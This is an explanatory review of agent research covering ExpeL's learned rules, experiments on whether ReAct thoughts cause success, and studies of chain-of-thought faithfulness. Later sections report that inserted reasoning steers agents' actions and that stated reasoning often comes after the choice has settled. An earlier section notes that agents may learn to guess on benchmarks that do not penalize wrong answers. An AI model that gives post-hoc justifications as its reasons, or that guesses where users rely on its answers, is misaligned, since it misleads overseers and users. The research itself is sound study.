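Andrew Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the experiments for *ExpeL*, short for experiential learning, in July and August 2023. They compared their agent to a student who works through practice problems several times and then sits the exam once. The agent gathers trajectories on training tasks, extracts rules from them, and then attempts each test task once. The models' weights stay frozen throughout.

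In the first stage, a ReAct agent attempts each training task. If it fails, it writes a reflection, as in Reflexion, and tries again, up to three more times. The reflections help it succeed on that task, and the program clears them before the next one. The program saves every trajectory, successful or not, in an experience pool.

The retries turn some failures into successes, which gives the agent more solved tasks to consult later. They also produce failed and successful trajectories for the same task. If the agent fails a game twice and solves it on the third attempt, the pool gains two fail/success pairs. Both trajectories in a pair have the same task and room, so a model can compare them to look for the decision that made the difference.

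### Extracting and editing the rules

In the second stage, GPT-4 reads the trajectories and maintains a numbered list of rules, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues call insights. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty list.
2. Match each failed trajectory with the successful one for the same task. For each pair, show GPT-4 the two trajectories and the current list, and apply the operations it returns.
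3. Divide the successful trajectories, which come from different tasks, into batches. For each batch, show GPT-4 the trajectories and the current list, and again apply the operations it returns.
4. Keep the list that remains.

Each batch contains eight successful runs from HotpotQA or ALFWorld, or four from WebShop. The pairs are meant to reveal mistakes, and the batches to reveal good practices that recur across tasks.

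GPT-4 can return four kinds of operation. Each rule r has an importance count n(r), which the operations change:

| Operation | When GPT-4 should use it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ADD | The lesson is very different from the existing rules and relevant to other tasks | Adds a new rule with n(r) = 2 |
| UPVOTE | An existing rule is strongly relevant | n(r) increases by 1 |
| EDIT | An existing rule could be more general or otherwise better | Replaces the wording, and n(r) increases by 1 |
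| DOWNVOTE | An existing rule contradicts or duplicates another | n(r) decreases by 1 |

When n(r) reaches 0, the program deletes the rule. Until then,

n(r) = 2 + upvotes + edits − downvotes

The prompt allows at most four operations per call and at most one on each existing rule. Removing a new rule takes two downvotes, so a single call can't do it. The prompt also requires GPT-4 to keep the rules short and general and not to mention particular trials, which should exclude notes such as the one about desk 1.

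The following example is invented. It shows four calls on household tasks, three with fail/success pairs and one with a batch of successes.

| Call | What the trajectories show | Operations | Counts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The failed run tried to use the microwave from across the room. The successful run walked over to it and found the egg in the fridge. | ADD 1: Go to an appliance before using it. ADD 2: Look for food in the fridge first. | Rule 1: 2; rule 2: 2 |
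| 2 | The failed run went back to the fridge again and again for an apple. The successful run found it on a table and walked to the microwave before heating it. | UPVOTE 1. DOWNVOTE 2. | Rule 1: 3; rule 2: 1 |
| 3 | The failed run tried to clean a cup away from the sink and searched the same shelf twice. | EDIT 1: Go to an appliance or sink before using it. ADD 3: Keep track of the places already searched. | Rule 1: 4; rule 2: 1; rule 3: 2 |
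| 4 | In eight successful runs, most of the food was on tables and countertops, and no run searched a place twice. | DOWNVOTE 2. UPVOTE 3. | Rule 1: 4; rule 3: 3; rule 2 deleted |

Each rule starts with a count of two, so one bad comparison can't remove it. Bad comparisons can happen because even a successful trajectory can contain pointless steps, and GPT-4 may draw the wrong lesson from them. But the count records only how often GPT-4 approved of a rule. The algorithm never runs the agent with and without a rule to see whether the rule helps. In the example, the advice about the fridge disappeared because of which kitchens happened to come up, and rule 1 has a count of four although GPT-4 has seen its present wording only since the third call.

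Andrew Zhao and colleagues printed lists of 13 rules for HotpotQA, 20 for ALFWorld and 15 for WebShop. Some rules are specific and useful, such as the advice to look for a pan on a stove burner or countertop before trying cabinets and drawers. Others, such as the advice to break a complex problem into smaller parts, would suit almost any task. The editing also left some duplicates. Two HotpotQA rules recommend searching for timelines and historical records, and two others recommend tracking each entity's attributes when comparing several.

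### One attempt at each new task

In the third stage, the agent's prompt contains the full list of rules and a few successful trajectories from the pool. The rules are the same for every task of that kind, while the trajectories change from task to task and replace the hand-written exemplars in an ordinary ReAct prompt.

The program finds solved tasks similar to the new one using an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares the new task's list with each solved task's list by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding up the results, which gives the inner product. It then retrieves the solved tasks with the highest inner products, up to six on HotpotQA and up to two each on ALFWorld and WebShop. For a game about cooling a pan, the program might retrieve one about cooling a pot, and the agent could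 copy most of the steps.

The agent then works through the task as a ReAct agent would. It gets one attempt and isn't told along the way whether it is on the right track. ExpeL needs success or failure signals only during training, whereas Reflexion needs them for the task it is trying to solve.

### Results on new tasks

Andrew Zhao and colleagues evaluated ExpeL on 100 HotpotQA questions, the 134 ALFWorld games and 100 WebShop requests. They split each set in half, had the agent learn from one half and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo chose the actions, and the stronger GPT-4 extracted the rules. To separate the effects of the two kinds of memory, they also tested one agent with only the rules and another with only the retrieved trajectories.

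| Agent | HotpotQA, success (%) | ALFWorld, success (%) | WebShop, average reward (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 28 | 40 | 66.5 |
| Rules only | 36 | 50 | 67.5 |
| Retrieval only | 31 | 55 | 67.0 |
| ExpeL (both) | 39 | 59 | 70.1 |

ExpeL beat ReAct on all three tests. The improvement on ALFWorld, about 25 more games out of 134, is too large to attribute to chance. The improvement on HotpotQA, 11 more questions out of 100, is weaker evidence, because a success rate in this range measured on 100 questions has a standard error of almost five points if the questions are a random sample.

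On HotpotQA and ALFWorld, ExpeL also did about as well in one attempt as Reflexion did in four. A Reflexion agent with the same model solved 40% of the HotpotQA questions and 54% of the ALFWorld games after three retries. On WebShop, ExpeL only came close to the lower end of Reflexion's success rates. Andrew Zhao and colleagues also combined the two methods by letting ExpeL reflect on and retry the ALFWorld games it had failed, which raised its score from 59.0% to 64.2%.

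The ReAct baseline on ALFWorld was weak, however. Both its 40% and ExpeL's 59% are far below the 78.4% that GPT-3 had reached with ReAct in 2022. The two results come from different models, and ExpeL's limit of 20 steps per game probably explains part of the gap, since even an expert program sometimes needs more than 50. An agent that often runs out of steps has a lot to gain from advice on where to look first. The experiments don't show how much the same rules would have helped a stronger agent.

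The test games may also resemble the training games more than you would expect from the split. Two of the games printed in the ExpeL paper, one about a pan and the other about a potato, list exactly the same furniture, including four stove burners and a toaster. If kitchens recur among the 134 games, some of them probably appear in both halves. The agent would then have been tested in some of the same rooms where it had learned, though on different tasks.

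### Why rules helped more on one test and past runs on another

Rules alone did better than retrieval alone on HotpotQA, with 36% against 31%. Retrieval did better on ALFWorld, with 55% against 50% for rules. On WebShop the two were nearly level, with success rates of 37% for rules and 38% for retrieval.

Andrew Zhao and colleagues attribute this to what each task requires. Most HotpotQA questions concern different people and places, so an earlier search about a magazine does little to help with a question about a basketball player, while general advice on rephrasing a failed search applies to both. In ALFWorld, success depends on giving the right commands in the right order, and a past run shows exactly what those are. WebShop requires both judgement about products and the right sequence of clicks.

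The explanation is reasonable, but the five-point differences behind it amount to five questions on HotpotQA and about seven games on ALFWorld. Better support comes from the separate task types in ALFWorld, although some of them have fewer than 20 games:

| ALFWorld task | ReAct (%) | Rules only (%) | Retrieval only (%) | ExpeL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | 50 | 61 | 73 | 83 |
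| Examine it under a lamp | 0 | 0 | 17 | 39 |
| Clean it and put it somewhere | 61 | 87 | 74 | 74 |
| Heat it and put it somewhere | 13 | 12 | 43 | 43 |
| Cool it and put it somewhere | 71 | 76 | 71 | 67 |
| Put two objects somewhere | 0 | 29 | 29 | 29 |

The lamp tasks show that a learned rule can leave out a necessary step. To succeed, the agent has to pick up the object, carry it to the lamp and switch the lamp on. In one game, the ReAct agent left the mug on its shelf, switched on the lamp elsewhere in the room and then tried to examine, open, lift and move the mug, all without effect. The learned rule about examining things is only to physically interact with the object instead of thinking about it, which the ReAct agent was already doing. A past run in which the agent takes a bowl to a lamp would have shown the missing step. With both rules and past runs in memory, ExpeL completed 39%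 of these games.

Heating tasks follow the same pattern. Rules didn't change the success rate, even though one of them was to use the microwave, while retrieving past runs more than tripled it. Retrieval also reduced invalid commands per game from 2.84 to 1.95, while rules alone reduced them to 2.34.

Cleaning and cooling are exceptions. Rules alone did best on both, and adding past runs lowered the success rate from 87% to 74% on cleaning and from 76% to 67% on cooling. With so few games, these drops could be chance, but they are a reason to doubt that the two kinds of memory always reinforce each other, which the overall averages seem to suggest.

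### What the agent did differently

Andrew Zhao and colleagues compared individual runs of the two agents and identified rules that might explain the differences. In the game with the pan, the ReAct agent planned to search countertops, cabinets and drawers. It wrote that it had found a pan when there was none in front of it, and it failed the task. The ExpeL agent went to the stove first and found the pan on the second burner. The rule about pans could explain this, but the agent's prompt also included successful runs from similar tasks, one of which may have shown a pan on a stove.

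A HotpotQA question asks which team a basketball player nicknamed "Scat" led to victory in 1939. The ReAct and ExpeL agents both used up their searches without finding a page that settled it. ReAct answered that no information was available. ExpeL reviewed its earlier results, found a player for the Oklahoma Sooners, and correctly gave that team as its answer. One of its rules was that after several failed searches, the answer may be in the observations already made.

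HotpotQA gives no credit for admitting ignorance and doesn't penalize wrong answers, so a guess can only raise the score. Part of the gain from rules may therefore come from the agent learning to guess on its last step. Guessing would be a bad habit in an agent whose user relies on its answers.

The longer prompts also made ExpeL more expensive to run. On HotpotQA, an average ExpeL run used about 4,300 tokens, the word pieces in which a model reads and writes text, compared with about 1,300 for ReAct. On ALFWorld, ExpeL used about 2,860 tokens and ReAct about 2,050.

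### Which parts of the method mattered

Andrew Zhao and colleagues replaced one part of ExpeL at a time. They tested changes to the rules on HotpotQA, where rules had helped most:

| Source of the rules | HotpotQA, success (%) |
|---|---|
| No rules or retrieval (ReAct) | 28 |
| Pairs, batches and reflections, read by GPT-4 | 29 |
| Written by people | 32 |
| Pairs and batches, read by gpt-3.5-turbo | 32 |
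| Pairs and batches, read by GPT-4 (ExpeL) | 39 |

Giving GPT-4 the agent's reflections as well removed nearly all of the benefit. Andrew Zhao and colleagues suspect that some reflections contained invented explanations, which then ended up in the rules. The mug and lamp example shows how this could happen. The false diagnosis in that note did no harm because the note also gave the lamp's location, but a model that removes the location to make the lesson general would keep only the false diagnosis.

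GPT-4 wrote more useful rules than gpt-3.5-turbo, which chose the actions in both cases. Andrew Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4 followed the instructions for the four operations more closely and hallucinated less. ExpeL's results therefore depend partly on a stronger model than the one being tested. When gpt-3.5-turbo both wrote the rules and chose the actions, the agent improved on ReAct by only four points.

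The comparison with human rules is weaker evidence than it appears. People studied the agent's mistakes and wrote ten rules, several of which concern format, such as using one command per step, not inventing commands, and not asking the user for help. But the ReAct agent already produced almost no invalid commands on HotpotQA, so such rules had little to correct. GPT-4's list is mostly about how to search and when to review the results. Another person might have written a better list, and the seven-question difference is small.

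When GPT-4 extracted rules only from the hand-written exemplars, and not from the agent's own experience, the agent did no better than ReAct. Rules from trajectories gathered without retries helped, but less than rules from the full pool. Retries provide both additional successes and the fail/success pairs, and this experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered more.

On ALFWorld, Andrew Zhao and colleagues tested three ways for the agent to choose past runs as examples. With random successful runs, it completed 42.5% of the games, barely more than ReAct's 40%. Choosing runs that contained a thought similar to the agent's latest one gave 48.5%, and choosing runs with similar tasks gave ExpeL's full 59%. A random run usually shows one of the other five task types, whereas the hand-written ReAct examples always match the test game's type. Much of the benefit of retrieval thus came from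 finding a nearly identical task.

### From questions to claims

Retrieval of this kind can't help when the agent has never solved a similar task, but rules might. Andrew Zhao and colleagues tested whether the rules from HotpotQA would help on FEVER, where the agent checks claims instead of answering questions. Given a few solved FEVER examples, GPT-4 condensed the rules into one paragraph of advice for the new task. The agent received this paragraph and the usual fixed exemplars, but no past runs of its own.

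| Agent | FEVER, success (%) |
|---|---|
| Act baseline | 58 |
| ReAct | 63 |
| HotpotQA rules, adapted without FEVER examples | 65 |
| HotpotQA rules, adapted with FEVER examples | 70 |

The transferred rules raised the score by seven points over ReAct when GPT-4 was given examples of the new task. Without those examples, the gain was two points, which is close to the margin of error.

The two tasks are similar. In both, the agent uses the same three Wikipedia commands and has a limit of seven steps. *KILT* (2020), a benchmark for tasks that require looking up facts, includes both datasets and bases them on a single snapshot of Wikipedia. Most of the transferred paragraph is advice on using the search commands: make the query precise, try synonyms, break the problem into parts, and check the result before answering. This advice would be useful for almost any task with those commands.

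The tasks do differ in what the agent has to look for and decide. Thorne and colleagues point out that a question usually contains the information needed to identify its answer, while a false claim may not mention the fact that refutes it. For example, the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai is refuted by a sentence calling Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island, but the claim doesn't mention Hawaii. Only about 12% of FEVER claims need evidence from more than one page, whereas HotpotQA questions generally require two articles. FEVER also has a label for insufficient evidence, so an agent can be correct when it declines to support or refute a claim, whereas declining to answer a HotpotQA question counts as a failure. The transferred paragraph still contains the advice to look for an answer in earlier observations, along with a reminder that the evidence might not be enough.

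The experiment is good evidence that rules can carry over to a different kind of answer when the tool stays the same. It doesn't test a new tool or environment, such as the household game instead of Wikipedia. It also doesn't include an agent whose advice GPT-4 wrote from the FEVER examples alone, so some of the seven points could come simply from having GPT-4 write instructions for the task. This is less likely given the HotpotQA experiment, where rules from exemplars brought no benefit, but that was a different task.

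### Rules that people can read and correct

Andrew Zhao and colleagues also argue that ExpeL is easier to inspect and control than a fine-tuned model. Its memory consists of sentences and trajectories, so a person can read it, delete a harmful rule or add one from an expert. In a fine-tuned model, the same lesson would be spread over many weights and hard to find and remove. Shinn and colleagues had similarly suggested that people could monitor a Reflexion agent's reflections before it uses a tool.

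The argument is strongest for errors that a reader can see in the rules. Anyone reading the HotpotQA list can spot the duplicates and delete them in a minute. If a shop changes its return policy, an employee can replace the old rule in the prompt without retraining anything.

It is hard to tell from reading a sensible-looking rule whether it helps. One of the ALFWorld rules tells the agent to limit the number of thoughts it writes in a row. This could save steps, or it could cut short a plan the agent needed, and you can't tell which from the rule's wording or its importance count. Finding out requires running the agent with and without the rule on enough tasks to see a difference. Andrew Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether people could improve a learned list by editing it. The closest evidence is that a list people wrote from scratch did worse than GPT-4's.

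Correcting a rule changes the agent's behavior only if the agent follows it, and Weixiang Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* that agents, including ExpeL, often ignore such rules. A long list is harder for a person to check and harder for the model to follow, because the model has more to take into account at every step. ExpeL put all its rules into every prompt, which was manageable with 20. Andrew Zhao and colleagues expected that an agent learning over a longer period would have to retrieve only the relevant rules, and later work on memory systems took up that problem.

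## Whether the thoughts cause the success: tests from 2024 on

A ReAct prompt differs from an ordinary agent prompt in several ways at once. Its exemplars contain more explanation, the model writes extra text before it acts, and the solved tasks closely resemble the new one. Any of these could produce the higher scores of 2022. Yao and colleagues credited the thoughts, and their account rests on three premises:

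1. Thoughts help because they come between actions, where they can take in the latest observation.
2. Thoughts help because of their content.
3. From one to six exemplars, the model picks up a skill that carries over to new tasks.

Yao and colleagues also described the prompts as easy to write, with no need to select the examples in any special way.

In *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) of Arizona State University tested all three premises. They kept ReAct's games and code but changed the exemplars. Their first version, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, released in May 2024, covered only ALFWorld. The 2025 journal version added WebShop, more models and the Act baseline.

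### The altered exemplars

In one ReAct exemplar, the task is to put a spray bottle on a toilet. When the agent finds the bottle, it writes that it has found it and needs to take it. Bhambri and colleagues made several changes to exemplars like this one:

- They moved all the thoughts to the start, as one plan that runs from finding the object to putting it down. In a further version, they also replaced the names with phrases such as "the object".
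- They replaced every thought with a placebo, a sentence about taking a deep breath and working step by step.
- They reversed the order of the steps within the thoughts.
- They inserted two commands that fail, such as putting down an object before picking it up. The printed exemplar for this version contains no thoughts. Another version adds thoughts that explain the failures.

The models copied whatever pattern they saw. These are the success rates on ALFWorld, in percent:

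| Exemplars | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4-0613 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thoughts (Act) | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| At the start, without names | 41.0 | 50.7 | 26.6 | 46.6 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Reversed order | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
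| Failed commands | 43.3 | 47.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| Failed commands, explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30.0 |

Bhambri and colleagues tested the GPT-3.5 models on all 134 games but, to save money, tested GPT-4 and Claude Opus on only 60, ten of each type. For those two models, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 6.5 points. Their printed 95% intervals are too narrow because they are as wide as they would be for 100 games.

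### Thoughts at the start or along the way

Moving the thoughts to the start raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate from 27.6% to 46.6%, a gain of about 25 games. It helped every OpenAI model in the table. Claude Opus did slightly worse, by only four games. Bhambri and colleagues concluded that ReAct's success does not come from placing thoughts between actions.

For ALFWorld, the evidence supports them. A plan to find an object, take it and put it down works in any room, and nothing in the house moves unless the agent moves it. Later thoughts can even do harm. In one game, a ReAct agent that had to put a pencil on a shelf rejected the first shelf because it was empty and the second because it had a mug on it, and it failed. The agent that wrote a single plan at the start succeeded.

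But an agent that plans at the start is still writing a thought. Three of the four models did 7 to 18 points better with that plan than with no thoughts, while GPT-4 did better without it. The results are therefore stronger evidence against where ReAct places its thoughts than against thoughts in general.

Position should matter more when the environment changes during the task. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a small file system in which an agent has to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. After some of the agent's commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file. The agent learns which file changed but not whether that file is now locked, so it has to work that out from the history.

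One test compared the agent's next command with and without a new announcement about a file, at moments when the agent had correctly noted whether that file was locked. The score is the change in how often the agent moved the file, counted as positive when the change went the right way. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no net response. With their old notes but no new reasoning, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 0.07, and the newer Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.11. When the models reasoned again before acting, the scores rose to 0.33 and 0.31. That is still a weak response, but a plan written at the start could not have allowed for the announcement.

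### Placebo thoughts

GPT-3.5-Turbo did about as well with placebo thoughts (30.0%) as with real ones (27.6%), and GPT-4 did better with the placebo. Bhambri and colleagues took this as evidence that the content of the thoughts has little influence on success.

The other two models don't fit that reading. With the placebo, Claude Opus fell from 56.6% to 30.0%, a loss of 16 games out of 60, and GPT-3.5-Instruct fell from 50.7% to 41.0%. They are also the only two models in the table that did better with ReAct than with Act, and the placebo left both below their Act scores. The evidence from Claude is firmer, because the first version of the study gave GPT-3.5-Instruct 44.7% with ReAct, level with Act.

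GPT-4 had the oddest results. It completed 70% of the games with no thoughts and 60% with failed commands and no thoughts, but between 27% and 40% with thoughts of any kind. The content of the thoughts made little difference, but a drop this uniform may come from the prompt's format. ReAct's prompt was designed for models that continue a text, and a model trained for chat may handle it badly.

In tests by Bhambri and colleagues, GPT-4o scored zero on every version of ALFWorld, including Act, because it wrote justifications before its commands and the harness couldn't parse the commands. The Claude models also scored zero until the researchers added an instruction to give one action at a time and nothing else. The same instruction lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to about 1%. A ten-point gap between two kinds of thought is hard to interpret when a single formatting instruction can change scores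 this much.

Mouseli and Moayedi ran a cleaner placebo test. They saved 400 moments from earlier runs for each model and changed only the text that came just before the next command. They then counted how often the model broke the rule about locked files:

violation rate = attempts to move or delete a locked file ÷ all attempts to move or delete a file

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B (%) | Qwen3.5-9B (%) |
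|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 40.4 |
| Dots, as many as the tokens in the model's own reasoning | 46.6 | 39.6 |
| Reasoning from another episode | 82.1 | 40.0 |
| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 31.7 | 15.6 |
| The model's own reasoning | 5.8 | 4.3 |

Each rate comes from only 25 to 128 attempts, but the advantage of the model's own reasoning is far too large to be chance. Extra text didn't help by itself, and neither did fluent reasoning about a different situation. The correct table helped much less than reasoning, because the models often moved files that the table listed as locked. Reasoning therefore seems to help partly by working out from the facts which command is permitted. However, both Qwen models have a built-in reasoning mode, so the result may not hold for the older models that Bhambri and colleagues prompted.

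### Exemplars from another kind of task

Bhambri and colleagues also kept ReAct's thoughts and varied other features of the exemplars, including whether they matched the test game's task type. The success rates are again in percent:

| Exemplars | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4-0613 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two from the same task type (ReAct) | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
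| Six, one from each type | 32.0 | prompt too long | 23.3 | 50.0 |
| One from the same type, one from another | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| Two from another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Shortest possible solutions | 20.1 | 39.5 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| Other goal locations and repeated steps | 30.0 | 42.5 | 20.0 | 46.6 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50.0 |

With two examples from another type of task, every model fell below 7%, and an older version of GPT-4 completed no games. GPT-3.5-Turbo still fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when it planned at the start. Bhambri and colleagues argue that the models were copying the steps of a nearly identical solved game and adapting the names, rather than reasoning about the task. They call this approximate retrieval.

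Part of the collapse has a simpler explanation. The prompt didn't list the available commands, so the agent could learn them only from the exemplars. In five of the six pairings, the exemplars lack a command that the new task requires. For example, the researchers paired heating tasks with exemplars about putting an object somewhere, which never show the command for heating, and lamp tasks with cleaning exemplars, which never show how to switch on a lamp. A person who had never seen the game might also fail under those conditions.

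Two smaller experiments avoid this problem because their exemplars showed all the necessary commands. In one, GPT-3.5-Instruct had to put two objects somewhere after reading exemplars with one object, and its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. In the other, it had to put an object somewhere after reading exemplars in which the agent heated an object first, and its success rate fell from 18% to zero. These results come from one weak model and a few dozen games at most, but they are better evidence of poor generalization than the main result.

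The test with synonyms is less convincing. Bhambri and colleagues meant to replace words such as "cabinet" with "cupboard", to see whether agents relied on exact wording. But the replacement also changed letters inside other words. In the printed exemplar, "open refrigerator 1" became "oballpointpen refrigerator 1", because "pen" was replaced with "ballpointpen", and "potato" became "saucepanato". GPT-3.5-Turbo may have failed because it copied a command that doesn't exist.

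Other researchers found that similar exemplars help. ExpeL's agent did much better with past runs of similar tasks than with random ones. The method in *DICE* (2025), which chooses new exemplars for a ReAct agent as it works, raised success on ALFWorld from 57.5% to 67.9%, and on games with two objects from 23.5% to 47.1%. These results support Bhambri and colleagues' practical objection to the claim that ReAct prompts are easy to design. Writing down one's thoughts takes little effort, but someone has to supply a closely matching example for each kind of task.

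### The conflict over WebShop

Bhambri and colleagues obtained far lower scores on WebShop than earlier studies. Yao and colleagues had reported 40.0% for ReAct with PaLM, and Andrew Zhao and colleagues 37% to 38% for ExpeL's partial variants with gpt-3.5-turbo. In the new tests, ReAct succeeded on 1.0% of requests with GPT-3.5-Turbo, 7.2% with GPT-3.5-Instruct, and 4% with both GPT-4 and Claude Opus. Nearly every other version of the prompt scored between 1% and 8%.

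Bhambri and colleagues attribute this to the sample of requests. They didn't have the exact requests from the ReAct experiments, so they drew 500 at random from the 12,000 in WebShop. They suggest that these requests may not have resembled the exemplar, as when both ALFWorld exemplars came from another task type.

That explanation is weak. Every WebShop task requires the same few steps, and a random sample of requests should still be for the usual kinds of products. Later results also make it unlikely that the requests or the models explain such low scores. *DICE* reports a ReAct baseline of 28.0% on 500 requests. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) reports 23.7% for GPT-4o with plain prompting, while Bhambri and colleagues measured 4.6% for the same model without thoughts and 2.2% with them. An additional run in their appendix, also on 500 requests, gives 8% and 4%. The low scores seem more likely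 to come from a problem with the harness or the output format, like the one that produced GPT-4o's zeros on ALFWorld, but no published test has settled the question.

Whatever the cause, these scores are weak evidence about whether thoughts help. GPT-4 and Claude Opus attempted only 50 requests each, so GPT-4's scores of 8% with Act and 4% with ReAct represent four purchases and two. When an agent almost always fails, removing its thoughts could barely lower its score, even if they were useful.

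### Agents with and without thoughts in 2025 and 2026

Later studies compare agents with and without thoughts on newer models, although with different prompts. Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025), in *ReflAct*, tested both kinds of agent on the 134 ALFWorld games, with one exemplar per prompt:

| Model | No thoughts (%) | ReAct (%) | ReflAct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 85.1 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3 | 53.0 | 66.4 |
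| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 29.1 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7 | 81.3 | 83.6 |

ReAct scored higher with all four models, by 7.5 to 27.6 points. The four included GPT-4o and the smaller Llama, which had both scored zero in Bhambri and colleagues' tests. Thoughts also helped in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments.

The last column also tests whether the content of the thoughts matters. A ReflAct agent, like a ReAct agent, writes before every action, but it describes its current situation in relation to the goal instead of planning the next step. Where a ReAct agent might write that it has found a spray bottle and should take it, a ReflAct agent writes that it is at the second cabinet and has found the bottle it must put on the toilet. With the small Llama model, this change doubled the success rate. With four other kinds of thought, such as stating only the situation or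 only the goal, the success rate stayed below 40%. These differences would be hard to explain if content had little influence.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, made the simplest comparison. Their two prompts differ only in an instruction to think step by step about which action best advances the task. They ran each test three times:

| Test | Qwen3-8B, without → with thoughts | Olmo-3-7B, without → with thoughts |
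|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, unseen games (success, %) | 24.9 → 39.3 | 0.3 → 10.9 |
| WebShop (success, %) | 18.2 → 15.5 | 11.5 → 12.5 |
| ScienceWorld (score out of 100) | 17.0 → 18.7 | 3.5 → 6.3 |

Thoughts made a large difference in ALFWorld, the household game, and a small one elsewhere. For Qwen3-8B on WebShop, they made the agent slightly worse. In *Depth Before Breadth*, however, ReAct raised the success rate of an earlier Qwen model of similar size from 7.8% to 19.5% on WebShop and from 14.8% to 31.2% on ALFWorld. This comparison is less controlled, because a ReAct prompt and a plain one can differ in more than the thoughts.

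Thoughts helped every model in the later comparisons on ALFWorld, so GPT-4's large loss with ReAct looks like an exception. The thoughts probably contribute to the agents' success. However, these models are small or date from 2024, and a much stronger agent could benefit less because it has fewer failures to fix.

### Whether thoughts explain actions

A person can learn why an agent acted by reading its thoughts only if the thoughts influence its actions and give the real reasons for them.

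Bhambri and colleagues measured how often a thought was followed by an invalid action on ALFWorld. This happened 40% of the time with GPT-3.5-Instruct, about 80% with GPT-3.5-Turbo, and about 90% with Claude Haiku, a small model. They conclude that the models can't act on their thoughts.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often the same models gave invalid commands when they hadn't just written a thought. Claude Haiku never managed to write correct commands in this game, so its 90% may have nothing to do with thoughts. An invalid command can also follow faithfully from a mistaken thought, as when the agent wrongly writes that it is holding a bottle and then tries to put it down.

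Changing the thought and watching the next action is a more direct test. Kim and colleagues did this with the small Llama model in a game about heating an apple. A relevant thought made the right command more likely, and a false one made wrong commands more likely. They also measured how widely the model spread its probability over possible actions, using the entropy

H = −Σ π(a | c) log π(a | c)

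where π is the agent's policy. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one action. Across the 134 games, it averaged 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. A thought thus narrows the choice sharply, whether or not it is right. In one failed game, the agent had found a soap bottle in a cabinet when it needed a bar of soap. It put the bottle back, and its next thought sent it to the same cabinet again.

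Mouseli and Moayedi swapped whole passages of reasoning between two versions of a history that differed only in whether one file was locked. Across 114 such pairs, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it used its own reasoning, but it moved the file in 43 pairs when given reasoning written for the unlocked version. When they changed the history and kept the reasoning the same, the decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs. Qwen3.5-9B behaved the same way, except in a harder version where a lock had switched during the episode. In that version, swapping the reasoning changed little.

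In these swaps, the models followed the written reasoning rather than the evidence they were given, and seem to have followed its conclusion in particular. When the researchers edited only the sentences about whether the file was locked and left the plan unchanged, the action changed in only one pair.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found a similar influence in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. The researchers added one sentence to its unfinished reasoning, stating that its second choice of move was correct. This sentence changed the model's preference every time when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and still did in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6%.

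In the same study, Okcu and colleagues also stopped the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move immediately. The preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where they could identify where the model stated its choice in words, the preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. Much of the reasoning therefore came after the choice had settled, and a reader could easily mistake a later justification for the cause.

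Agents also don't always act on what they can correctly report. In three of the grid-world failures, the model answered that a wall blocked its chosen direction but moved that way anyway. When Qwen3-8B ran without reasoning in the file system, nearly all of its violations on log files involved files that were last described as "locked" and had not changed status since. Yet when asked about such unchanged files, the model could tell locked from unlocked almost perfectly. Asking an agent what it knows is therefore a poor way to find out what determined its action.

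Liu and colleagues tested both removing the reasoning and replacing it. At 400 points in ALFWorld games, a model had to choose between an expert's action and an alternative that the untrained model had proposed:

| Condition | Original Qwen3-8B (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice with its own reasoning | 45.00 | 86.50 |
| Correct choice with no reasoning | 46.25 | 80.75 |
| Correct choice after inserted wrong reasoning | 2.25 | 50.75 |
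| Chose the action that the wrong reasoning favoured | 81.75 | 28.25 |

Removing the original model's own reasoning barely changed its accuracy, but the model usually followed wrong reasoning that someone else had inserted. Inserted thoughts can therefore easily steer an agent even when its own thoughts don't improve its choices.

The trained model had learned through reinforcement learning to pick the expert's action. It gained almost six points from its own reasoning and followed the inserted reasoning much less often. That makes the agent safer when a thought contains a mistake, but also harder to interpret, because its action usually differed from the one recommended in the inserted reasoning.

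## Whether an agent succeeds every time

Most comparisons of agents with and without thoughts report an average success rate. An agent that averages 80% might fail occasionally at every task or always fail at the same fifth of them. The difference matters to anyone who gives an agent the same job every day, such as processing refunds.

### How pass^k works

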